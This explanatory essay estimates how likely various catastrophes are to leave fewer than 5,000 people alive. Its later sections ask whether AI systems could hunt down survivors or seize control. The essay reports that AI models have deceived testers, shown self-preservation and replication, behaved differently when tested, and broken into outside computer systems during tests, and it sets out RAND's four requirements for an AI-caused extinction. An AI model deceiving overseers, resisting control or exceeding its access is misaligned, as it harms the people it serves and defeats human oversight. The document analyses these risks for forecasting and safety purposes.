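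The decline of the indigenous population of the Americas gives a rough idea of how fast the survivors could plausibly dwindle. If that population fell from 60 million to 6 million between 1492 and 1600, it shrank by an average of 2.1% a year through repeated epidemics, war and forced labour. A population that shrank that fast for 70 years would lose 78% of its people, so it would fall below 5,000 only if it started with fewer than about 22,000. Survivors of a modern catastrophe might do worse, since they could face a damaged climate and most of them wouldn't know how to live off the land. But for tens of millions of people to dwindle to 5,000 in 70 years, their numbers would have to fall about six times as fast as those of the peoples of the Americas did.

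### Three levels of initial loss

Rodriguez imagines three catastrophes, which kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of a world population of eight billion. She estimates how likely each is to lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Dead at first | Left alive | Other damage | People she expects to last | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Millions to hundreds of millions, if civilisation collapses at all | Exceedingly unlikely |
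| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling, possibly a lingering disease | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

(One sentence in her essay has "fairly likely" for the third case. As a reader pointed out, this is a slip, since her summary and conclusion both have "fairly unlikely".)

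Much of her argument depends on what survivors would inherit. She expects the food in shops and warehouses to feed billions of people for between a few months and a year. People would fight over it until there was enough for everyone still alive, when fighting would become more dangerous than sharing. In the first case, she thinks this would leave hundreds of millions of people or fewer, and the remaining food might then last up to a decade, giving them time to learn to farm, fish and hunt. Between one and two billion people already farm mainly to feed themselves, and she assumes at least a tenth of the farmers still alive could carry on. Traditional farming might support up to three billion people, and hunting and gathering around 10 million.

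To see whether people could learn the necessary skills from books, she checked a popular survival handbook for what lost explorers had needed to know, and found almost all of it. Hunting a seal is much harder than reading how to do it, but survivors would also have knives, lighters, tarpaulins and fishing rods, and they would need only some of their attempts to succeed.

One reader thought that collapse made no sense in the first case, because half as many people need half as much food and could farm the better half of the land with the better half of the machines. Another replied that if a disease were killing half the population, workers would stay away from power stations and food factories, and that starving people might hunt edible animals to extinction, leaving less for foragers than their ancestors had. Even if the second reader is right, it is hard to see how four billion survivors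 would dwindle to 5,000.

The third case is much closer to the threshold. There would be enough of even the scarcest food to feed 800,000 people for 50 years, but most of it would spoil long before then. Rodriguez worries more that the survivors would be too thinly spread to form lasting communities. If they lived in bands of ten scattered evenly over the world's land, each band would be about 40 km from the next. People could walk that far, and they would tend to meet at rivers, roads and abandoned cities. With only 8,000 survivors, the bands would be more than 400 km apart.

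She expects droughts, storms and outbreaks to reduce the 800,000 to tens of thousands, and she thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 initial survivors. This is a personal guess. She spent no more than ten hours on any one part of the analysis and calls it a first step. The range still seems reasonable, and it includes the 22,000 that the American comparison gives for a fall below 5,000.

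The risk of falling below 5,000 differs most clearly from the risk of extinction when a population is only a little above 5,000. Suppose 8,000 people live in eight villages of 1,000, and each village independently has a 50% chance of surviving. The chance that all eight die out is 1 in 256, but the chance that fewer than five survive is 64%. If extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, a fall below 5,000 must become more likely than not at a higher number.

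### Independent groups and shared causes

Rodriguez supports her view of the third case with a calculation. If the survivors live in *n* separate groups, each with a probability *q* of dying out, and the groups' fates are independent, the probability that all of them die out is *q*^*n*. With 800 groups of 1,000 people, each 99% likely to die out, that is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. The 99% figure is very pessimistic, because over 70 years it would mean that every group had a 6.4% risk of dying out each year.

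On average, eight of the 800 groups would last, with 8,000 people in total if their size didn't change. The chance that fewer than five would last is about 10%, so on these assumptions a fall below 5,000 is some 300 times as likely as extinction. If each lasting group had also shrunk to 500 people, ten groups would have to last to keep the total at 5,000, and the chance of a fall below that would rise to 72%.

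In reality the groups' fates would be partly linked. To see how much this matters, let *c* be the probability of one shared cause that kills every group. Then

probability of extinction = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*^*n*.

The table keeps the 800,000 survivors and the 99% chance that each group dies out, and sets *c* first at zero and then at 5%, an invented figure.

| Groups | Extinction, no shared cause | Below 5,000, no shared cause | Extinction, with shared cause | Below 5,000, with shared cause |
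|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 groups of 100 | Practically zero | 1 in 8,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 45% | 45% | 48% | 48% |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 92% | 92% | 93% | 93% |

With 800 groups, the shared cause makes extinction more than 150 times as likely. Doubling the number of groups would cut the chance that they all die out separately to about 1 in 10 million, but the probability of extinction would still be 5%, because spreading out protects people only from dangers that strike one place at a time.

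The bottom two rows show how much the result depends on the 99%. Rodriguez thinks 99% is too high for larger groups, and sets her upper limit at 90% for a group of 10,000 and 80% for a group of 100,000. With no shared cause, the chance of extinction is then about 1 in 5,000 for groups of 10,000 and 17% for groups of 100,000. She seems right, because it is hard to see what would kill everyone in a region of 100,000 people without also killing people everywhere else.

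Groups can also share a fate without any single event that kills them all, because they would all face widespread damage to soil and climate, and nobody knows how severe it would be. If that damage is equally likely to leave every group with a 1.9% chance of lasting or every group with a 0.1% chance, the average is still 1%. But the chance of extinction rises from 1 in 3,000 to 22%, and the chance of a fall below 5,000 from 10% to 50%, because nearly every group fails in the harsher world. A tiny probability that comes from multiplying hundreds of separate risks is therefore unreliable when conditions after a disaster are very uncertain.

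Few ordinary dangers would reach every group of survivors. Natural disasters killed over 3.5 million people in 1931, the worst year of the past century by Rodriguez's account, but that was less than 0.2% of the world's population. She also considers the risk that some of the roughly 440 civilian nuclear reactors might melt down if nobody looked after them. The Chernobyl accident contaminated less than 60,000 square miles, and most of that area was not lethal. Australia, which has one reactor, covers nearly three million square miles. She is more worried about a disaster that leaves all the survivors in one small region, where a single drought or attack could reach them all. Years of global cold, or a disease that persisted in soil or animals, could reach all the survivors even if they were far apart.

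### How small a population can be and still last

Whether a few thousand people could recover depends on the minimum viable population. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. In 2007, Lochran Traill and colleagues reviewed published estimates for 212 species and found a median of about 4,200 individuals. The estimates differ partly because they include different dangers and cover different periods, from a century to several thousand years.

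Very small groups can die out through bad luck alone. If the next generation of a band consists of six children, there is a 1 in 32 chance that they are all boys or all girls. With 20 children, the chance is about 1 in 500,000. One capsized boat could drown every adult who knows how to fish. Before modern medicine, about half of all children died before adulthood, so women needed to have about four children each to keep numbers steady. Two infertile couples might doom a band of ten people but would have little effect on a town of 1,000.

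Inbreeding works more slowly. Most people carry a few harmful gene variants that do little damage unless a child inherits the same one from both parents, and this happens more often when the parents are related. Geneticists measure the danger with the effective population size, which for simplicity one can call the breeding population. It is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate as the real one. If *M* men and *F* women have children, it is roughly

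breeding population = 4 × *M* × *F* / (*M* + *F*).

A group of 50 men and 50 women has an effective breeding population of 100. A submarine crew of 140 men and 10 women has an effective breeding population of only about 37, and the small number of women would also limit how many children the group could have.

A breeding population of size *B* loses a fraction 1/(2*B*) of its genetic diversity in each generation. With 50 people that is 1%, and with 500 it is 0.1%. About three generations separate 2030 from 2100, so even a breeding population of 50 would lose only about 3% by then. Inbreeding is therefore very unlikely to take humanity below 5,000 this century. It matters more for whether a few hundred survivors could last for centuries afterwards.

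Published figures vary partly because people confuse breeding population with head count. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed a rule of thumb that a species needs a breeding population of 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough diversity for the long term. If the breeding population is a third of the total, which is plausible for humans, those numbers correspond to 150 and 1,500 people. In many wild species the share is closer to a tenth, which would raise the totals to 500 and 5,000.

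Falling below these numbers doesn't make extinction certain. Rodriguez cites a genetic estimate that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Ashkenazi Jews have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their growth is good evidence that a population can survive inbreeding. It is little evidence that so few people could survive alone, since Ashkenazi Jews lived in towns among millions of other people and traded with them.

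The tournament's threshold of 5,000 is higher than most estimates of the minimum population humans need to survive. Four thousand people who could reach one another would therefore have a fair chance of recovery, but they would be in much greater danger if they were split into 400 bands of ten that never met.

### What past bottlenecks show

A bottleneck is a period in which a population becomes very small before growing again, and it leaves traces in the genes of later generations. In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, Hu and colleagues (2023) claimed to have found evidence of an extreme one in 3,154 present-day genomes. Their method, FitCoal, estimates past population sizes from how common different gene variants are today. They concluded that human ancestors numbered about 1,280 breeding individuals between roughly 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. Haipeng Li, who co-led the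 work, put the population loss at about 98.7%, according to Scientific American's *Human Ancestors Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago*.

The figure of 1,280 refers only to breeding individuals, though it was widely reported as a head count. If a third of the population were breeding, the total would have been about 3,800, which is below the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000. If a quarter were breeding, the total would have been about 5,100.

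Many scientists doubt that the bottleneck happened. Nicholas Ashton of the British Museum said that a global crash doesn't fit the archaeological and fossil evidence, according to the Taipei Times (2023). The study's team replied that the early humans then living in Europe and Asia might not be our ancestors. If they weren't, the bottleneck was a crash in one population while other humans were alive elsewhere. The geneticist Stephan Schiffels was "extremely skeptical" that the team had allowed for the statistical uncertainty.

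Later work has mostly strengthened these doubts. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, note that the signal appears in African populations but not in others, although they all share the same ancestors from that time. They think the signal is probably a product of the method, which tends to find a sharp bottleneck even where there was none. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than a similar model without it.

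Li's team has since defended the result. The Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in 2026 that FitCoal found a bottleneck in simulated data that contained one, while a rival program called mushi missed it. This test doesn't address the critics' main complaint, which is that FitCoal also detects false bottlenecks. The team also found no significant difference between African and other populations, and pointed to a gap in the African fossil record, but that gap could mean either that there were few people or that few fossils have survived. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* gives a milder estimate, in which the breeding population fell from 100,000 to 10,000 at about the same time.

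The Toba eruption in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, is even weaker evidence. In the 1990s some researchers suggested that it caused a volcanic winter that left only several thousand people alive. Archaeologists have since found stone tools both below and above the ash in southern India, and signs that people on the South African coast lived through the eruption without much trouble. The genetic evidence doesn't show a single worldwide crash either. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* found that breeding populations declined very unevenly between about 120,000 and 30,000 years ago. The Khoisan of southern Africa fell to 74% of their earlier peak and the Yoruba of West Africa to 31%, while Europeans and Asians fell to 9% and 8%. Small groups leaving Africa would explain this pattern better than a single eruption would.

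The founding of new populations is much better documented. The economist Robin Hanson cites genetic estimates that groups of about 70 people colonised both Polynesia and the Americas. These estimates cover only the founders who left descendants, so the groups that arrived were probably larger. An even smaller group settled Pitcairn in 1790, made up of nine mutineers from the *Bounty*, six Polynesian men and about a dozen women. Ten years later only one of the men was alive, and most of the others had died violently. But the women and their children survived, and by 1856 the island had nearly 200 people. A group can apparently recover from losing almost all its men if its women survive and it has enough food.

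Other small populations died out. The Norse settlements in Greenland lasted more than 400 years and had perhaps two or three thousand people at their height, but they were gone by about 1500. Some inhabitants may have left by ship. The climate had become colder, trade with Europe had declined, and the settlers apparently never adopted the hunting methods that kept their Inuit neighbours alive. Unlike most survivors of a nuclear winter, the Norse already knew how to farm in a cold country.

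Bottlenecks that humans survived can also make survival look easier than it is. Everyone alive descends from populations that recovered, so our genes contain no record of the ones that didn't. If the disputed bottleneck was real, it shows that a few thousand skilled foragers can last for more than 100,000 years, but not how often such a small population would last that long.

### Social collapse

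A disaster's indirect effects could kill more people than the disaster itself. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, argues that modern societies are rich because they combine many specialised skills, machines and institutions, each of which is worth little without the others. A nuclear engineer is of little use in a country without reactors, and a city can't function for long if its water or power fails. People may also lose trust in institutions. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe might accept one to save his life. If people expect that, they stop relying on courts, and then have less reason to plant or build anything that someone else could take.

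Rodriguez is more optimistic about how people would treat one another. Sociologists find that people mostly cooperate after earthquakes and floods. She accepts that this may not apply to a worldwide collapse, since people cooperate partly because they know help is coming. But even without help, a village that already grows its own food might still be able to feed itself after losing its medicines and spare parts.

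Hanson also tries to estimate how often disasters of each size occur. For many kinds he uses a power law, like the one that Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied to terrorism and war, in which the chance that severity exceeds *s* is roughly

*k* × *s*^(−*α*),

where *k* and *α* are constants that depend on the kind of disaster. A small *α* means that the largest events cause most of the deaths. For war deaths, Hanson uses an *α* of 0.41, so a war that kills ten times as many people is only about 2.6 times as rare.

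No war has come close to killing everyone, so he has to guess how the curve continues. He considers two possibilities. In one, everyone is about equally vulnerable, and a severe enough war leaves nobody alive. The chance that everyone dies is then roughly 1 in 1,000 a year. In the other, people differ greatly in how well they can resist, so each further reduction in the number of survivors takes a much stronger disaster. The chance of a war that leaves fewer than 100 people is then about 1 in 500,000 a year, and his formula gives a chance of about 1 in 100,000 a year for fewer than 5,000.

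The first version gives about a 7% chance that the population falls below 5,000 between 2027 and 2100, and the second gives about 0.07%. Both use the same record of past wars and differ only in what Hanson assumes about the last survivors. The second is more realistic, because an office worker in London is more vulnerable to nuclear war than an islander in the South Atlantic. But neither estimate is very reliable, since no war in the record killed even a tenth of humanity.

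His second version also implies that only one in 50 survivors of the disaster itself would live through the social collapse that follows. Hanson calls this part of the model speculative. If it were right, a disaster that left fewer than 250,000 people alive at first would end with fewer than 5,000, and the 800,000 in Rodriguez's third case would become 16,000. That last figure is consistent with her own guess of tens of thousands, which she reached in a different way.

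### Disasters that strike together or in sequence

Ladish's conclusion that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction covers only nuclear weapons. In *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"* (2020), Carl Shulman agreed with him about present arsenals but thought that future wars could be far worse. An all-out nuclear war would make countries more likely to use their other weapons at the same time. The Soviet Union worked on pandemic weapons for that situation, and future armies might have swarms of drones that could kill people in bunkers. Shulman suggested that these weapons together might cause extinction where nuclear weapons alone would not. He also estimated that if the United States and China raised total military spending to its 1950s share of the economy and put half of it into nuclear weapons, each could build more than 20,000 intercontinental missiles.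 Warheads could number in the millions after a decade or so.

A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave 83 million people. A second that killed 99% of the survivors would leave 830,000, and a third would leave 8,300. Three unprecedented disasters would leave humanity just above the 5,000 threshold, and further losses over the next decade could take it below.

This assumes that each disaster would kill the same share of the others' survivors as of the whole population. If the same remote communities were safe from all three, many more people would survive. But the disasters could make one another worse. Cold, hungry people are more likely to die of disease. In a nuclear winter, refugees would head for the few countries that still had harvests, such as Australia and New Zealand, and could bring an infection with them.

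War could also slow a pandemic. As Rodriguez notes, a pathogen would have trouble reaching everyone once people had largely stopped travelling. The effect would depend heavily on when the pathogen began to spread. A virus that spread through airports for a month before the war might already be on most inhabited islands, but the same virus might never leave the continent if it escaped from a ruined laboratory a year after the war.

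A second disaster could also come much later. A comment under *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. A war could end international cooperation or lead to the release of biological weapons while the defences against them were in ruins. Rodriguez's estimates mostly leave out such second catastrophes. Survivors could be exposed to them for a long time, because even at 1% growth a year, a population of 800,000 would take more than 900 years to return to 8.3 billion.

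She doubts that survivors who could barely feed themselves would be able to use weapons of mass destruction against one another. One reader objected that they might get such weapons working again before they had rebuilt courts or treaties, and that some would want revenge after billions of deaths. This objection is fair for the first few years, when many weapons would still work and some of the people trained to use them would still be alive, but it becomes weaker later. Many modern warheads need tritium, a form of hydrogen, half of which decays every 12 years, so they would gradually become unreliable without a working nuclear industry.

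## Whether AI systems could find and kill the last survivors

An AI system that was trying to kill everyone could go after the people it had missed, so the things that leave survivors in other catastrophes would protect them less. People in remote places can escape a virus if no traveller carries it to them, but their distance would only delay a machine. An AI system could also return to a village that had survived by luck. After a nuclear war, conditions improve as fallout fades and the sky clears, whereas an AI system could use the same years to build more machines.

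Suppose a catastrophe leaves *S* people alive, and each later round of pursuit kills a share *f* of those who remain. After *n* rounds,

survivors = *S* × (1 − *f*)^*n*.

A cause that reached 99.99% of humanity would miss 830,000 people. If an AI system then hunted the survivors in rounds, each killing 90% of those left, 83,000 people would be alive after one round, 8,300 after two and 830 after three. This assumes that everyone is equally easy to find. If 1% of the 830,000 lived where the system's methods never worked, those 8,300 people would survive every round, and the system would need new methods to bring humanity below 5,000.

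### RAND's three cases

RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They had reasoned that humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they counted only literal extinction.

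RAND's researchers found nuclear weapons the least threatening of their three cases. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people making them, or it might take control of weapons without permission. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". Vermeer argues, much as Ladish does, that some people would survive even if an AI launched every warhead.

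The team couldn't tell whether engineered pathogens were a likely route to extinction, but they couldn't rule them out. Vermeer thinks that designers could probably get close to 100% lethality and that AI could help a disease spread quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off once they knew what was happening. To cause extinction, an AI would have to search for those communities and reach them some other way.

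The most worrying result concerned geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, even if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes could make the whole planet too hot for people. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and said it might refute their hypothesis, although they couldn't say what an AI would contribute.

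Heat on that scale would reach everyone, so nobody would have to look for survivors. But making the gas would be much harder to keep secret. Vermeer points out that the few hundred million tonnes needed is less than the plastic the world makes in a year, but plastic is one of the world's largest industries. In 2018 scientists discovered that someone was probably making a banned gas, CFC-11, because emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the amount needed here.

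An actor could also combine methods. The team noted that a pathogen wouldn't have to kill nearly everyone if something else killed the people it spared, and that a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. They concluded that none of their scenarios could cause extinction by accident. To succeed, an AI would need all of four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

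RAND's standard is literal extinction, which is stricter than the XPT's threshold of fewer than 5,000 survivors. But the XPT's threshold would be only slightly easier to reach, because far more than 5,000 people live in the kinds of community that Vermeer expects to isolate themselves.

### An AI that already had control

A month later, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the RAND team had made a critical mistake. The group argues that those who seize power seldom do so by killing all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. At the same ratio, an AI could take over the world after killing about a million people, far too few to count as a global catastrophe. The group argues that once the AI was in control,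 it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. A commenter on the reply put the time available at billions of years.

The Observatory is right that an AI in secure control would escape some of the constraints that RAND's team relied on. For example, it would no longer have to hide what it was doing. But Rotterdam is a weak comparison, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already overrun much of their country, and the Germans then governed the country largely through Dutch officials. A government can surrender only for the people it governs, and the Sentinelese wouldn't know that anyone had surrendered. The XPT's question also stops at 2100, so the AI wouldn't have unlimited time.

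Another reader objected that the reply should have given a concrete example of how an AI could kill everyone, and that it had shifted from killing people to controlling them. A response to this objection said that a ruler with complete control can do whatever it likes with a population, as past genocides show. That seems correct for people the ruler can find. After a secure takeover, the number of survivors would depend more on the AI's goals than on how well people could defend themselves.

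People could also lose control without anyone dying. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes a model by the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon, the mathematician on the extinction report. In the model, people gradually lose the ability to set and pursue their own goals as AI systems come to shape every option they are given. Boudreaux thinks there may be no clear moment when this happens. Some estimates of the chance of AI "doom" count a loss of control along with extinction, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

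### The argument from logistics

In the team write-ups from the 2022 XPT that Hadshar quotes, one team said perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI was that even a hostile superintelligence would need enormous resources to track down and kill all but 5,000 people. An AI that wanted only raw materials would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for survivors. Another team didn't expect an AI to exterminate the world's raccoons, because they would pose little or no threat to it, and thought the same was true of people living tribal lives in remote parts of Papua New Guinea. A third expected the United States, Russia, China and other military powers to attack mines, chip supplies and robot factories while an AI was still trying to gain control of them.

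Forecasters on the other side replied that an advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has thought of. There is some precedent for this, since a general in 1900 could not have planned for nuclear missiles or satellites. But the same argument would support a forecast of almost any disaster, and unknown technologies could also protect people. One team noted that AI might make it easier to design countermeasures against a bioweapon, although mass-producing them would take time.

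New technology would still have to obey physics. One team imagined an AI that lowered the amount of oxygen in the air to stop metal from corroding. This would affect everyone, so the AI would not need to search for survivors. But the atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning fossil fuels uses up less than 40 billion tonnes a year. To remove half the oxygen in 75 years, an AI would have to use it up about 200 times as fast as fossil fuel burning does today. It could do that only after its industry had grown far larger than ours.

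### How long a search would take

The argument from logistics is partly about cost, and a rough calculation can test it. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. Suppose that an aircraft flies at 200 km an hour for ten hours a day, and that its cameras cover a strip one kilometre wide. It would survey 2,000 square kilometres a day. These are round numbers chosen for the example, and real aircraft could do several times better or worse. The time for one pass over all land is then

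days = land area / (number of aircraft × area each surveys in a day).

One pass wouldn't find everyone. To reduce 830,000 survivors to fewer than 5,000, the search would need eight passes if each found half of the people still alive, or 49 if each found a tenth. The table assumes that something else kills everyone the aircraft find, and that the killing takes no extra time.

| Aircraft | One pass | 8 passes | 49 passes |
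|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 years | 1,600 years | 10,000 years |
| 100 | 2 years | 16 years | 100 years |
| 1,000 | 75 days | 1.6 years | 10 years |
| 10,000 | 7 days | 60 days | 1 year |
| 100,000 | Under a day | 6 days | 5 weeks |

If the aircraft found only a tenth of people on each pass, a hundred of them would probably take too long to matter before 2100, while 10,000 would take a year. A fleet of 10,000 is not implausible, since the world already has more than 400,000 small civil aircraft, though nearly all of them need human pilots and mechanics. Even if each aircraft surveyed only 200 square kilometres a day, a tenth of the assumed rate, 10,000 could finish the 49 passes in ten years.

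Conservation projects that remove animals from islands provide some evidence of how costs rise towards the end of a search. Felipe Cruz and colleagues reported in 2009 that removing more than 79,000 wild goats from Santiago, a Galápagos island of 585 square kilometres, took about four and a half years and cost $6.1 million. Removing the last 1,000 cost $2 million, or $2,000 each, compared with about $50 each for the others. At the same average cost per square kilometre, a similar operation across all the world's land would cost about $1.6 trillion, between 1% and 2% of annual world economic output.

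People are much better than goats at hiding and fighting back, so the true cost could be many times higher. Even so, the comparison suggests that the XPT team was only partly right about resources. A search would be far too expensive for an AI with some stolen money and rented computers, but one that controlled an economy as large as today's might be able to afford it.

### What the search estimate leaves out

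Forest, caves and ruined cities would hide many survivors from aircraft flying overhead, and some people would learn to stay out of sight. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese soldier, remained on the Philippine island of Lubang from 1944 until 1974, despite several attempts to find him, because he didn't believe the war had ended. The island covers about 125 square kilometres, which the aircraft in the calculation would survey in less than an hour.

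Onoda had only a few companions, and by the end he was alone. A community that raises children and grows food leaves more traces. To keep humanity above the threshold, at least 5,000 people would have to stay hidden at the same time, with enough contact with one another to have children. But the passes are less independent than assumed in the table, because dense forest that hid a camp from the first pass would probably hide it from the tenth.

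The table covers only land. The oceans are more than twice as large, but almost everyone at sea would have to come ashore when the food ran out. The calculation also assumes that survivors don't resist. After a catastrophe that had already killed nearly everyone, few organised armies would remain to shoot down aircraft or attack airfields. Resistance would matter much more at an earlier stage, when governments still had working weapons and the AI was still building its machines.

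The search would need little fuel by today's standards. A light aircraft that burns 40 litres an hour would use about 30 million litres for one pass over the world's land. All 49 passes would take about 1.5 billion litres, less than a tenth of the oil the world now uses in a day. It would be harder to keep wells, refineries, pipelines and airfields working after most of the people who run them had died.

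Repair is a similar problem. The 49 passes would take over 36 million flying hours. If each flying hour required an hour of maintenance, one mechanic would need 18,000 years of full-time work to do it all. The machines would also need engines, tyres, cameras and batteries, and someone or something would have to run the factories that make them.

### Who would keep the machines running

In 2022 the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within a second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argued in response that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself, because AI systems run on electricity and computer chips, and people supply both. Power stations need staff and spare parts. Data centre processors last about five to seven years, and only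 a few companies can carry out each step in making new ones. Their engineers learn much of this work through apprenticeship and experience, and other companies have struggled to copy it.

An AI might learn to do all these jobs itself, but it would have to practise first or risk its future on untested skills. AI Impacts expects that people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade or force people to keep working, though it would need the cooperation of specialists in many countries. This argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. One that didn't care about its own future might kill people even if doing so destroyed it, as some human murderers do.

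As long as an AI needs human workers, it has a reason to keep more than 5,000 people alive. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has more than 80,000 employees. If an AI spared only them, the population would still be at least 16 times the threshold, not counting the people who grow their food or supply their machines. Those workers might have no freedom, in which case humanity would have permanently lost control without falling below 5,000 people.

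A critic of the argument agreed that an AI would need people for at least some time, but thought the argument left out obvious ways to reduce that dependence because it was not worked out from the AI's point of view. The criticism is fair, because an AI that could run on a small part of today's computing power could replace broken chips from a large existing stock, which might last for decades. But it would still need electricity, and any search for survivors would need mechanics and fuel.

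*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* reaches a similar conclusion. Without robots, an AI could either kill everyone and itself or rule over living people. To rule the world after humanity was gone, it would first need robots that could build more robots and run an industry about the size of the world economy. The essay suggests that this could take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty.

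A year seems far too short, because an industry that began at a thousandth of the size of the world economy would have to double ten times to match it, or about once every five weeks. At recent growth rates, the world economy takes more than 20 years to double. The author also accepts that so much industry would be hard to hide. Microscopic machines that copy themselves might multiply quickly and unnoticed, but many people doubt that anyone could build them.

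An AI also builds factories before killing everyone in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. They call the scenario one of many possible futures. In that ending, which Vitalik Buterin quotes in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it kills most people with biological weapons, and drones then kill the few who are left, such as sailors on submarines and people in bunkers.

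AI 2027 is a detailed story about what its authors thought might happen, so it provides no evidence that machines could find the last survivors. It covers that part in half a sentence, without saying how many drones there are or how long they take. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the biological attack is much less certain to succeed than the story suggests, and asks what would happen if the people under attack had powerful AI too. The story is more useful for the order of events. Consensus-1 attacks only after it has an industry that doesn't need people, which AI Impacts argues an AI would have to build first.

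### RAND's four requirements in late 2026

A goal is the easiest of the four things to supply, because a person can give one to an AI. In 2023 an anonymous user told an AI agent to destroy humanity, and it did little more than search the web and post messages on Twitter. There is no public evidence that any AI system has formed a lasting goal of this kind by itself.

There is already some evidence that AI systems can deceive people. Vermeer wrote in 2025 that developers had observed a capacity for scheming and deception in their systems. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication among the warning signs that researchers have found in advanced models. It also warns that models may behave differently during testing, which would make all these abilities harder to measure. But misleading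 a tester is much easier than hiding the growth of a worldwide industry from every government for years.

AI systems have also taken harmful action without instructions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. This is much stronger evidence of autonomous action than RAND's team had, but entering a computer system is only one step towards controlling the machines connected to it. The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, before those disclosures, judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, although some of those abilities were improving.

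AI systems would have many machines to control. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, count millions of robots in use, including self-driving cars, drones and household machines. They worry that robots could one day greatly outnumber the officials responsible for protecting the public from them. But most of these machines do only one kind of work. A robot vacuum can't repair a generator, for example, and delivery drones can't help run a mine.

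AI systems are furthest from meeting the requirement to operate without human maintainers. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, or roughly one for every 800 workers worldwide, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Some factories can run for days or weeks with nobody inside. The Japanese company Fanuc has long used robots to build other robots this way, but people still supply the parts, fix breakdowns and keep the power on. No company has shown that it can run a complete supply chain, from mine to finished chip, without human workers.

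That could change within the period the XPT's forecasts cover. Vermeer and colleagues write that general-purpose AI models for robots still have many problems to overcome before they are practical, but they think someone could plausibly build a generally capable robot in the near future. They quote an American policy group that considers widespread use of humanoid robots increasingly feasible within a decade. Companies want such robots to make up for worker shortages, and China's government is paying to develop them.

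The argument that people would notice an AI building its own industry would be weaker if companies and governments had already built robot-run mines, power stations and chip factories for ordinary commercial reasons. An AI system wouldn't have to hide their construction, only take control of them later. By then, fewer people might know how to do the work themselves, a problem that Vermeer and colleagues foresee for the repair of infrastructure after an attack.

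## Whether AI systems would have reason to kill everyone

An AI system that had taken over the world's mines, power stations and robot factories might be able to kill everyone, but it would also need a reason. Most writers on this subject assume a successful misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests seize lasting control, and then estimate how many people would die. Their figures therefore don't measure how likely a takeover is.

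Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives the most detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), though he calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time on average, and that there is about a 25% chance it would kill everyone. He considers three ways this could happen. AI systems might kill people to win or keep control, build so much industry that the Earth became uninhabitable, or kill people as an end in itself. The percentages in the table are his, and the last column is a rough judgement.

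| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance that everyone dies | Would it reach isolated villages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing to win or keep control | Not stated (25% of people die on average) | 5% | Only if the weapon spreads too far |
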